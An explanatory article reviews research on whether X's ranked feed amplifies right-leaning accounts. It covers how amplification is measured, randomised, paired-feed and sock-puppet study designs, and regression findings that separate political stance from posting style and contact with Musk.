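# Do ranking algorithms favour one political side, or reward how its accounts behave?

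## How does a ranked feed decide whose posts are seen, and how is a political gap measured?

Social media platforms show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts by other people and organisations. Software now selects and orders the posts in most feeds, and politicians, researchers and users have argued for years over whether it gives one political side a larger audience than the other. Much of the research concerns Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. Several studies of the platform found that right-leaning accounts gain more from ranking than left-leaning ones do. The behavioural-incentive explanation for this political gap is that ranking favours certain ways of posting and certain positions in the network, which are more common on the right. A competing explanation is that ranking favours the political stance itself.

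### Chronological and ranked feeds

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Twitter worked this way until 2016. A post reached people beyond its author's followers only when users chose to repost it to their own followers.

In a ranked feed, an algorithm chooses the posts and their order. On X, this is the "For you" tab. X's help pages describe it as a mix of posts from accounts the user follows and recommended posts from accounts the user does not follow. Researchers call these in-network and out-of-network posts. Ranking can therefore change an account's audience by moving its posts up or down in its followers' feeds and by showing them to users who do not follow it.

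Scoring every post for every user would take too much computing power. Platforms usually begin with a step that takes little computation and gathers a limited set of candidates, then use a machine-learning model to score only those, according to an essay on amplification from the Knight First Amendment Institute. On most platforms, the score is essentially a prediction of engagement, meaning how likely the user is to react to the post in some recordable way. Arvind Narayanan explains in another essay for the institute that companies use engagement because they can see within seconds whether someone liked or ignored a post. They may also care about advertising revenue or whether users come back next month, but they cannot trace either to a single post.

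The predictions draw on past behaviour. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes models that estimated whether a user would like, repost or reply to a post. The inputs included the post's topic, the user's history, the response to the author's earlier posts and how often the user and author had interacted. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The system keeps changing, so a result from one year's feed may not carry over to the next. In October 2026, Musk said that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, as reported in *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read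 Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

### Amplification

Researchers usually express the effect of ranking as amplification, which compares an account's or a group's reach in the two kinds of feed:

amplification = (reach in the ranked feed ÷ reach in the chronological feed) − 1

Reach is the number of users who saw at least one of the posts being measured, adjusted for any difference in size between the two audiences. Huszár and colleagues counted a post as seen when at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

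Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people use a ranked feed and another 1,000 use a chronological one. Posts by Party A reach 200 people in the chronological group and 300 in the ranked group, so their amplification is 300 ÷ 200 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Posts by Party B reach 240 and 480 people, so their amplification is 100%. Ranking increased the reach of both parties, and the political gap is the 50 percentage points between them. An amplification of 0% would mean equal reach in both groups, and a negative figure would mean less reach in the ranked group.

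The measured gap can depend on whether parties or individual politicians are compared. A party might have two politicians, and 100 people see each one in the chronological feed while 150 do in the ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 50%. If both politicians have the same audience in each feed, the party's amplification is also 50%. But if the same 100 people see both in the chronological feed, and two separate groups of 150 see them in the ranked feed, the party's reach grows from 100 to 300, an amplification of 200%. Two parties can therefore differ widely as groups even when their individual politicians are amplified equally. Huszár and colleagues report both figures for this reason.

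An alternative measure subtracts instead of dividing. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) counts how many distinct participants saw each account in each feed and takes the difference. In its politically balanced sample of 376 people, 56 saw the New York Times in the chronological feed and 23 in the ranked one, a difference of −33. The first measure would give about −59%. Subtraction gives less weight to tiny accounts, for which division treats a move from one viewer to two as a doubling. A difference of zero does not indicate neutral treatment here, because the ranked feeds held fewer distinct accounts overall, about 11,800 against 22,900, and the average account lost viewers. The results are therefore informative only when one group of accounts is compared with another.

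The chronological feed, which both measures treat as a neutral baseline, is only partly neutral. Users choose whom to follow partly from what ranking has already shown them, so an account that ranking favoured last year has more followers this year and a stronger position in the chronological feed too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's amplification essay illustrates the problem with a simulation of 100 accounts with interchangeable interests, some of which get an artificial boost in the ranking. After 50 rounds in which users follow some of the accounts they see, the essay measures amplification at different levels of the current boost. When that boost is small, the favoured accounts appear to lose reach under ranking, although the algorithm is still helping them.

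Evidence from real users supports this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, moved some users from the chronological to the ranked feed for seven weeks. Afterwards, the share of posts by conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of users who had never switched. So comparing the ranked feed with the chronological feed will tend to understate an advantage that has built up over time.

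X's "Following" tab, for years the obvious baseline, now ranks posts from followed accounts by default, using Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. A writer for PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the change to the previous November. NDTV reported that users could switch back to chronological order through a menu, but the PiunikaWeb writer could not find the option on an Android phone in February. Anyone who now records that tab without checking the setting may be comparing one ranked feed with another.

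### Study designs

The most reliable way to measure the effect of ranking is to assign feeds at random. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, compared these users with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start in everything but their feeds. But people on the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through ranking and reposted, so the measured differences probably understate the effect of ranking.

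Random assignment can also show how a feed affects its readers. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid American users to stay on one feed or the other, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. This design can measure changes in users' opinions and in the accounts they follow. Because the researchers worked without X's cooperation, their sample was far smaller than Twitter's own, and they had to take most participants' word that they had kept to the assigned feed.

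A paired-feed study compares two feeds belonging to the same user. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts of their ranked feeds while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Because both feeds belong to one user at one moment, differences in taste between users cannot explain the differences between the feeds. However, the ranked feed still reflects what the algorithm has learned about that user. If someone habitually lingers on angry posts, their ranked feed will contain more of them, and the comparison alone cannot show how much of this is due to the person's habits and how much to the platform's rules. For this reason, Efstratiou and colleagues, who reanalysed these data account by account, call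 their work a description of what users experienced and make no firm causal claim.

Other researchers replace human participants with sock puppets, which are accounts they run to record what a platform shows them. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) set up 120 of them on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Some followed left-leaning accounts, some right-leaning and some a balanced selection. Because researchers control everything a puppet does, they can see what the platform shows a given profile before personal habits affect it. The drawback is that real people click, linger and argue, and ranking responds to that. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara measured how much X amplified the users it recommended most to partisan puppets, using the balanced puppets' timelines as the baseline. Twitter's own experiment used a different baseline, so the two sets of percentages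 are not directly comparable.

### Left, right and neutral labels

To measure a political gap, researchers must first decide which accounts are on the left and which are on the right. Elected politicians can be classified by party membership, which is a matter of public record. Huszár and colleagues identified 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries this way, but legislators write only a small part of the political material on the platform.

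For news, the same team used two sets of published ratings, from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, which place outlets on a scale from left to right. The ratings largely agree on right-leaning outlets and differ most on left-leaning ones, which Ad Fontes tends to rate as more neutral. The pattern of amplification changed depending on which ratings the team used.

Most accounts belong to neither politicians nor newspapers, but their audience can suggest which way they lean. Efstratiou and colleagues calculated the share of each account's followers in their sample who leaned right, and put an 80% confidence interval around it, a range that allows for the small number of followers. They labelled the account right-leaning if the whole range lay above one half, left-leaning if it lay below, and neutral if it included one half. An account with three followers in the sample, all of them right-leaning,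 gets a right label because its range starts at about 0.65. If only two of the three lean right, the range starts at about 0.32 and the account stays neutral. About 10% of accounts received a left or right label. The neutral group includes both accounts with no politics and accounts with too few followers in the sample to classify. The labels also reflect an account's audience more than its content. For example, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is labelled right-leaning.

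Finally, researchers can label individual posts. Milli and colleagues asked participants to rate each political post they read on a scale from far left to far right, and asked GPT-4, a large language model, to do the same. The two sets of ratings led to similar results. Readers' own politics can affect their ratings, and GPT-4 saw only the text of each post, without images or linked pages.

### Holding other characteristics constant

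A raw gap measures how differently two groups fared, but not why. Suppose there are 100 right-leaning and 100 left-leaning accounts, and ranking adds ten viewers to every account that posts agitating content (posts that stir up controversy or conflict) and none to calm accounts. If 30 of the right-leaning accounts and 10 of the left-leaning ones are agitating, the right gains an average of three viewers per account and the left gains one, so the raw gap is two viewers per account. The adjusted gap, which holds agitation constant, is zero, because agitating accounts gain ten viewers and calm accounts gain none whichever side they are on.

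Regression is a statistical method that makes this kind of comparison with many characteristics at once. For each characteristic, it estimates a coefficient, which is the difference in the outcome associated with that characteristic among accounts that are alike in the others included. Researchers say they have "controlled for" those other characteristics. They can adjust only for what they have measured, and whether they should hold a given characteristic constant is a separate question of cause and effect.

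When a variable consists of categories, each coefficient measures the difference between one category and a chosen reference category. Efstratiou and colleagues used neutral accounts as the reference for political leaning, unverified accounts for verification status, and accounts that Musk had not replied to or reposted for contact with the owner. The political gap is therefore the difference between the right-leaning and left-leaning coefficients, and can't be read from either one alone. For example, if the coefficient were zero for right-leaning accounts and −2 for left-leaning accounts, right-leaning accounts would do no better than neutral ones but would still be two viewers ahead of left-leaning ones.

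A result that is "not significant" can also be misread as proof that there is no difference. By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true difference was zero. Gauthier and colleagues found that users who moved to the ranked feed were 2.3 percentage points more likely to follow a political activist, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.8. The result narrowly misses significance because the interval includes zero, but the data fit an effect of four points at least as well as no effect.

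Small groups make this worse. Among the government accounts that Efstratiou and colleagues studied, the share of agitating posts was 19 percentage points higher on the right than on the left. There were only 13 right-leaning and 22 left-leaning accounts, and the difference was not significant. The researchers attribute this to a probable lack of statistical power, meaning too few cases to detect a difference of that size. To conclude that there is no gap, one needs an estimate close to zero and an interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that would matter.

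### Possible causes of a gap

Before Musk took over Twitter, many Republicans and conservatives believed that it was restricting their reach. Since then, critics have accused Musk of increasing his own reach and that of accounts close to him or his views, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*.

One possibility is stance-based bias, in which a ranking system gives an account more or less visibility because of the account's politics. The system could use a political label or a deliberate stand-in for one. Two accounts that behaved identically but held opposite views would then get different levels of visibility.

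Under the behavioural-incentive explanation, those two accounts would fare alike. The gap would arise because one side does more of what ranking favours, such as posting agitating content, or because its accounts are closer to the centre of the network. Huszár and colleagues raised a version of this idea when they suggested that differences in how parties use Twitter might explain the disparities they found.

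The owner may also intervene. Musk could order a change to the ranking system that makes particular accounts more visible, or he could draw attention to them without changing the code by replying from his own account, which a very large number of people see.

More than one of these causes can act at once. For instance, if an owner mostly replies to combative accounts on one side, those accounts may gain reach from both their tone and the owner's attention. Comparing average reach in the two feeds will show only the combined effect.

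## Do right-leaning accounts gain more than left-leaning ones from ranking on Twitter and X?

Ranking on Twitter and X helped the right more than the left in most comparisons that researchers made between 2020 and 2024. They found the gap before and after Musk bought the company, and in both Twitter's own records and feeds that outsiders collected. Its size depends on whether they counted parties, posts or accounts. Twitter's researchers could not detect a gap for individual politicians.

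### Parties and news outlets in 2020

Huszár and colleagues ran the largest and oldest study. They used Twitter's long-running experiment, in which a random 1% of users kept the chronological feed, to track posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts between 1 April and 15 August 2020. The legislators served in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. The researchers counted original posts, replies and quote posts but not plain reposts, and measured reach only within each legislator's own country.

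All the major parties reached more people in the ranked feed, some with an amplification above 200%. The main party of the right gained significantly more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

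The results remained similar when the team removed senior ministers and opposition figures from the British and Canadian data, so a few famous politicians do not explain the gap. Being in power does not explain it either. The Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom and were in opposition in Canada, and across the seven countries neither government nor opposition parties consistently gained more.

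Parties at the extremes, such as Vox in Spain and Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, generally gained less than mainstream parties in the same country. If these parties also post more agitating content, their smaller gains count against a simple version of the behavioural-incentive explanation, which would predict larger ones. But the researchers did not measure the tone of posts.

For American news, the gap was smaller and less certain. The team examined about 100 million posts that linked to articles from outlets with a political rating. Anyone could have written these posts, so the results show how far an outlet's articles spread, not the reach of its own account. Under the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained only slightly more than the left, whose amplification was 12%. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, the furthest-left group had the lowest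 amplification, 10.5%, and the other groups differed little from one another. Outlets within a group also varied. AllSides places both BuzzFeed and Vox on the left, but BuzzFeed's amplification was −2% and Vox's was 16%.

### Why individual politicians showed no gap

Huszár and colleagues also calculated amplification for individual politicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Some politicians reached fewer people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while others had an amplification of up to 400%. The team tested whether party made a difference using a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the party labels at random and checks how often this produces a difference as large as the real one. They found no significant association between a politician's party and amplification, even in Canada, where the gap between the parties was 124 percentage points.

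Both results can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap, which could open a gap between two parties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party has two politicians and ranking raises every politician's audience from 100 people to 150.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| People who see each politician, chronological feed | 100 | 100 |
| People who see each politician, ranked feed | 150 | 150 |
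| People who see both politicians, chronological feed | 50 | 50 |
| People who see both politicians, ranked feed | 120 | 30 |
| Party's reach, chronological feed | 150 | 150 |
| Party's reach, ranked feed | 180 | 270 |
| Party's amplification | 20% | 80% |

Each politician has an amplification of 50%, so comparing individuals shows no gap. But the parties' amplification differs by 60 percentage points, because ranking showed Party A's politicians mostly to the same people and each of Party B's mostly to different people.

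The two measures also weight politicians differently. The individual comparison counts a party leader and an unknown backbencher equally, whereas very active and widely seen politicians dominate the party figure. A party whose best-known members gain the most can therefore show a large gain as a group even if its typical member gains little.

The party figure measures how many people hear from a party at all, which matters in an election. The individual figure is better suited to testing whether ranking treats politicians differently because of their party. If Twitter had added a bonus to every post by a right-wing politician, individual right-wing politicians should have gained more than their left-wing counterparts. No such difference was detected, which is evidence against a large bonus. A small one remains possible, because it would be hard to detect when individual results range from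 below zero to 400%.

Huszár and colleagues suggested that the parties' different strategies on Twitter explain the gap, but they did not test this and left the cause to later research.

### Conservative and liberal posts in 2023

By the summer of 2023, Musk owned the platform and the ranking system had changed. As part of their experiment, Gauthier and colleagues asked American users to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. 784 people ran it at the start of the experiment and 599 at the end, yielding 268,532 posts from each type of feed. They used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to label each post's political leaning and the type of account that wrote it.

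Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the ranked feed than in the same person's chronological feed, a gain of 2.9 percentage points. Liberal posts were 3.1% more common, a gain of 1.0 percentage point. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in the ranked feed, at 33.0% of all posts against 17.1%, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Ranking can therefore amplify one side more while people still see more posts from the other.

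Account type made a larger difference than political leaning. Posts from news outlets were 58.1% less common in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists were 27.4% more common. The average shares in each feed, published by Gauthier and colleagues, show how this affected the two sides. "Other" posts are each side's total minus its news and activist posts, and come from entertainment accounts, officials and everyone else.

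| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% | −56% |
| Conservative, news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% | −59% |
| Liberal, activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +25% |
| Conservative, activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +31% |
| Liberal, other | 10.6% | 13.2% | +25% |
| Conservative, other | 3.0% | 4.8% | +60% |
| All liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3% |
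| All conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | +17% |

The total for conservative posts is 17% here rather than 19.9% because the 19.9% comes from a regression that compares each user's two feeds.

Ranking reduced the presence of liberal and conservative news outlets by similar proportions, and increased that of activists on both sides by similar proportions. But in the chronological feed, activists wrote 58% of conservative posts and only 40% of liberal ones, while news outlets wrote 22% of conservative posts and 27% of liberal ones. A ranking system that demoted all news outlets and promoted all activists, regardless of their politics, would therefore help conservatives more.

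The mix of account types explains only part of the gap. If each type of conservative account had changed at the same rate as its liberal equivalent, conservative posts would have become about 7% more common. That is more than the 3% increase for liberal posts but well short of the actual 17%. By this calculation, the mix explains about a quarter of the difference between the two sides. If the conservative rates are applied to both sides instead, it explains almost none. Most of the remainder comes from the "other" posts, which increased by 60% on the conservative side and 25% on the liberal side. These broad types show little about how an account behaves, so a finer division might explain more.

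Posts in the ranked feed were also far more popular, with a median of 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed. One would expect this from a system that predicts engagement, but the likes are partly a result of the ranking, since a post shown to more people has more chances to collect them.

In the same experiment, people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. Switching the other way had no detectable effect, and neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

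### Sock puppets in 2022 and 2024

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, recorded the feeds of 18 puppet accounts from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the US midterm elections and just after Musk's purchase. Each puppet began by following one Democratic or Republican Senate candidate. Twice a day, it followed more accounts, found either through reposts by accounts it already followed or through Twitter's suggestions. Five puppets ended up with mostly left-leaning networks, five with mostly right-leaning ones and eight with mixed ones. The puppets never liked or posted anything. The researchers saved the first 50 posts from each feed twice a day, collecting 90,544 posts in all.

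The team scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right), largely according to whose posts that author reposted. The ranked feed's authors were 0.12 points further to the right. The difference between puppets that followed right-leaning networks and those that followed left-leaning ones was 1.54 points, so on this evidence, choosing whom to follow had about 13 times the effect of choosing a feed. The two effects are harder to separate for real users, because using the ranked feed leads people to follow more conservative accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues found.

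An average like this can also move to the right when the feed contains no right-leaning posts. If six posts in a feed of ten come from authors scored −1 and four from authors scored 0, the average is −0.6. If a post about football by an author scored 0 replaces one of the six, the average becomes −0.5. Duskin and colleagues suggest this may explain the shift for puppets with left-leaning networks, whose ranked feeds contained less election content than their chronological feeds (24.9% of posts, against 30.5%). It does not explain the shift for puppets with mixed and right-leaning networks, because their feeds moved away from the political centre, towards more right-leaning authors.

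Two years later, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* focused on out-of-network posts. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara set up left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced puppet accounts, plus 30 that followed nobody. They collected 9.79 million posts from the puppets' ranked feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024.

The puppets that followed nobody come closest to a new user about whom X knows almost nothing. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ranked the accounts shown to these puppets by exposure, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Among the top 20 accounts, right-leaning ones received 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9%; the rest went to accounts without a clear leaning. The gap was narrower among the top 100, where the shares were 31.4% and 20.8%.

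These figures show that X's default feed leaned right during the election, but they do not measure amplification, because an account that follows nobody has no chronological feed to compare with. If the most popular political accounts on X that autumn were mostly right-leaning, a system that showed newcomers whatever was popular would have produced the same result. Each puppet also needed at least three interests to sign up. The researchers chose these at random, but they acknowledge that such settings could still have had some influence.

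The partisan puppets saw more of their own side and less of the other. The accounts that gained most in the left-leaning puppets' feeds had an average amplification of 36.8%, compared with 30.3% for the equivalent accounts in the right-leaning puppets' feeds. These figures mainly measure how much X adapts its recommendations to the accounts a user follows. The baseline is the balanced puppets' feeds, which are also ranked, so any advantage that ranking gives right-leaning accounts in everyone's feed largely cancels out. The higher figure for the left is therefore not evidence of an advantage across all users. Testing for one requires a baseline without ranking.

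### AI-driven accounts in November 2024

None of these puppets reacted to the posts they saw. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model control the accounts instead. They wrote 14 personas based on US survey and census data, each with an age, gender, location, education and political outlook, and set up 80 accounts for each persona, or 1,120. GPT-4o read each post along with the persona's description and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The experiment ran from election day, 5 November 2024, to 28 November. Each account had eight short sessions a day, four in each feed, and together the accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

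In this study, amplification is the relative difference between a type of post's share of the ranked feed and its share of the chronological feed. It doesn't measure how many people saw the posts. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, and their share of the ranked feed was 23.3% larger. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feed, and their share of the ranked feed was 6.1% smaller, but that difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −14.6% to 2.1%).

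The researchers fixed each persona's politics before it saw any posts, so they could compare the results for left- and right-leaning users without inferring anyone's politics from behaviour that ranking had already influenced. They defined polarising posts as those that set social or political groups against each other in a moral conflict, and used a standard classifier to identify toxic language.

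| Amplification of | All users | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Polarising posts | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic posts | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

The ranked feed increased right-leaning posts by almost the same amount for right-leaning and left-leaning users. If personalisation were behind the increase, left-leaning users should have seen fewer of these posts, or at least a much smaller increase. Morosini and colleagues therefore read it as a level effect, meaning ranking raises the amount of right-leaning content for everyone. Left-leaning posts did not get a similar boost, even among left-leaning users, who should have been the most receptive to them.

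Personalisation still played some part. Ranking disadvantaged left-leaning posts significantly more among right-leaning users than among left-leaning ones, which an effect that was the same for all users would not explain. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar combination among real users. Conservative posts made up a larger share of political content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, both for Democrats (9.3% against 5.4%) and for Republicans and independents (54.2% against 52.4%), but ranking promoted activists more strongly to users on their own side.

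A level effect also has several possible causes. A rule that favoured conservative posts would produce one, and so would a rule that favoured polarising posts if more of them came from the right. In the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, popular right-leaning posts may also simply have been more common among the out-of-network posts X could choose from.

Right-leaning users saw 24.5% more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed but no detectable increase in toxic ones, so a general preference for toxic language cannot explain the rise in right-leaning posts. Polarising posts, which are closer to agitating content, did increase for both left- and right-leaning users, so a preference for them remains a possible behavioural explanation.

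The 80.3% figure is a relative change in a rare type of post. Across all users, toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed. It is not known why only left-leaning users saw more of them. Another study of X, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that the platform shows more ragebait (posts designed to make people angry) to users who say they are Democrats. The reason is also unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

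The method has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o may not react to posts as a person with the same politics would, and its instructions encouraged it to like a post, follow an author or open the replies at least once every five posts. All the accounts were new, and X may treat new accounts differently from established ones. They also chose their first follows from a page of X's suggestions. X's recommendations therefore helped shape the chronological feed too, which may be one reason right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common there as left-leaning ones.

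### The behaviour of the posting accounts

Random assignment and sock puppets let researchers control which people or accounts read the feeds, but not the accounts that write the posts. Twitter's experiment gives good reason to think that ranking caused the Canadian Conservatives' larger gain. But Conservative and Liberal politicians may have posted at different times, on different subjects and in different tones, and any of these differences could have affected how their posts were ranked.

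The same problem affects the studies of individual posts. Morosini and colleagues report that right-leaning posts and polarising posts both gained from ranking, but they measure each type separately. If many of the right-leaning posts that gained were also polarising, their tone might explain the whole increase. Gauthier and colleagues' data allow comparisons between accounts of the same type, which partly controls for behaviour, but two activists can post in very different ways.

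To separate the effect of an account's political stance from that of its conduct, researchers need to measure the account's tone, how much it posts about politics, its network position and other traits. Efstratiou and colleagues added such measurements in a study that also found the raw gap in real users' feeds from February 2023.

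## What happens to the gap when posting style and network position are controlled for?

Efstratiou and colleagues compared accounts that were alike in posting style, verification and contact with Elon Musk. Among these, accounts on the right gained no more from Twitter's ranking than politically neutral ones, which fits the behavioural-incentive explanation. Accounts on the left still did worse than neutral ones, and the measured behaviour does not explain that difference.

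### Participants and labels

The study uses the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues collected from 806 Americans between 11 and 27 February 2023. The feeds contain about 205,000 appearances of 171,000 different posts from 63,400 accounts. Twitter released code for its ranking system on 31 March, so the feeds probably came from that version or a very similar one.

More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so an account popular on the left reaches more of them than an equally popular account on the right. Efstratiou and colleagues therefore kept all 188 right-leaning participants and paired each with the left-leaning participant most similar in race, gender, education, age, income and main reason for using Twitter, for a total of 376 people. The pairing made the two groups more alike in gender, race, age and reasons for using Twitter, and slightly less alike in education.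 It left out 430 left-leaning participants, but analyses of the full sample gave largely the same results.

Political labels are based on an 80% confidence interval for the share of right-leaning followers, so the majority an account needs to be labelled depends on how many of these 376 people follow it. All four must lean the same way if it has four followers in the sample, eight if it has ten, and 30 if it has 50. A label indicates a very one-sided audience for an account with few followers in the sample, but only a moderate majority for one with many. The researchers also tried intervals from 70% to 95%, and simple cut-offs with no interval, and the results were consistent.

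The researchers measured the change in an account's reach by counting the participants who saw the account rather than the posts they saw from it. Someone who follows only a few accounts sees each of them often, so a handful of such participants could distort a count of posts. A repost counted as an appearance by the original author, so the chronological feeds include some accounts that the participant did not follow.

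### The gap before adjustment

In the chronological feeds, left-leaning accounts tended to reach more participants than right-leaning ones. In the ranked feeds, right-leaning accounts reached more.

Musk's account gained the most, reaching 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one, during weeks when Twitter was reportedly boosting his posts. The conservative comedy duo the Hodgetwins gained 39 viewers and the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec gained 32. The accounts that lost the most viewers were mostly news organisations and other official accounts. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, fell from 46 viewers to 3, the Associated Press fell from 52 to 12, and Netflix lost 29. The researchers took these lists as a sign that the kind of account mattered as well as its politics.

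They also checked whether participants' choices of whom to follow could explain the pattern. For each group of participants, they calculated what share of the accounts in the ranked feed would lean left or right if the feed had the same political mix as the accounts the group followed. They then compared these expected shares with the actual ones, using all 806 participants.

| Participants | Left-leaning accounts: expected share | Actual share | Relative difference | Right-leaning accounts: expected share | Actual share | Relative difference |
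|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 39% | −13.6% | 7% | 14% | +104.9% |
| Independents | 30% | 24% | −19.8% | 22% | 29% | +31.1% |
| Republicans | 6% | 5% | −27.7% | 50% | 57% | +12.6% |

Right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as Democrats' follows would predict. The increase is proportionally large partly because Democrats followed so few of these accounts. Almost any source of posts with a more even political mix than their follows would have raised the figure.

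However, ranking gave Republicans more right-leaning accounts and fewer left-leaning ones, which a more even mix cannot explain. It favoured the right in all three groups, as it did for the AI-driven accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran in 2024.

### What the regression included

To find out what explained the gap, the researchers ran a regression on the 2,667 accounts that at least three of the 376 participants followed. They capped the most extreme 1% of changes at each end so that a few accounts like Musk's would not dominate the result.

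The regression includes two measures of posting style, both from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model. The first is the share of an account's posts that are about politics or social issues. The model's labels agreed well with participants' own labels for 30,600 of the same posts, particularly where several people had rated a post.

The second is the share of posts that are agitating. The researchers used the model to label each post as "stirring up conflict" or not. They preferred this to existing measures of toxicity because a post can provoke people without being rude. Their example is a claim that a politician is trying to destroy America, which insults no group but could anger both the politician's supporters and opponents.

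The researchers measure network position only by whether Musk replied to an account or reposted it between 28 October 2022, which they give as the date of his takeover, and the end of the study. He had done so for 217 of the 2,667 accounts. Musk's account was the most central in both feeds, so the researchers treat contact with him as a sign of closeness to the centre. The measure does not capture an account's links to other prominent users.

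The table lists everything in the regression and how each characteristic was related to the change in reach when the others were held constant.

| Characteristic | Result |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning, compared with neutral | No detectable difference (p = 0.92) |
| Left-leaning, compared with neutral | Loss (p < 0.001) |
| Larger share of agitating posts | Gain (p < 0.001) |
| Larger share of political posts | Loss (p < 0.001) |
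| Reply or repost from Musk | Gain of about 1.5 viewers (p < 0.001) |
| Verified business, compared with unverified | Loss (p < 0.001) |
| Verified government account, compared with unverified | Loss (p = 0.04) |
| Twitter Blue subscriber, compared with unverified | No detectable difference (p = 0.39) |
| More followers on Twitter as a whole | No detectable difference (p = 0.14) |
| More posts with links, photos or GIFs | Loss, largest for links |
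| More posts with videos | No loss |

Here, "significant" means a p-value below 0.05, and gains and losses are relative to similar accounts. Because the average account lost viewers, a "gain" is often a smaller loss.

### Musk, agitation and official accounts

Contact with Musk had the largest positive effect. An account he had replied to or reposted had about 1.5 more viewers out of 376 than a similar account he had not, or about four more per 1,000 users. The researchers report a Cohen's d of 0.93, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large.

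Agitating posts helped an account and political posts hurt it, so calm political accounts did badly on both counts. Accounts that posted more about politics also tended to post more agitating content, with a correlation of 0.61. The results imply that if 20% of posts were agitating on both a political account and one mostly about sport, the political account would do worse, and that among equally political accounts, the more agitating ones would do better.

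The result for government accounts seems to conflict with Twitter's 2020 experiment, in which all the major parties gained reach. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered a different period and several countries, and defined political accounts differently. Their estimate is also based on only 65 government accounts and is barely statistically significant.

The loss for links may come from a system designed to keep people on Twitter, since a link takes them elsewhere. Milli and colleagues saw the same tendency in individual posts. The first ten posts in the chronological feed averaged 0.40 links each, compared with 0.11 in the ranked feed.

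Together, these characteristics account for about 26% of the variation in how much accounts gained or lost (an adjusted R² of 0.263). The individual effects can still be real even though most of the variation is unexplained. But other characteristics also affect reach, and some of them may be more common on one side than the other.

### The remaining left–right gap

Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited because of their behaviour, and not necessarily because of their politics. This is a fair reading of the comparison between right-leaning and neutral accounts, but the political gap is the difference between right and left, which is hard to judge from the result for the right alone. The researchers report no test of that difference with the controls in place.

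A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a significant gap between left and right probably remains after adjustment, although the direct test is missing. A p-value below 0.001 means that the estimate for the left is at least 3.3 times its standard error (the typical size of its random error). A p-value of 0.92 means that the estimate for the right is only about a tenth of its standard error from zero. If the two standard errors are similar and the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is at least 2.2 times its own standard error, and anything above about 2 counts as significant. The true ratio is probably higher, because both estimates use the same neutral accounts, so their errors tend to move together.

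The controls may have removed most of the raw gap or only a modest part of it. To measure the reduction, the researchers would need to run the regression twice on the same accounts, first with political leaning alone and then with all the controls. They report only the second regression.

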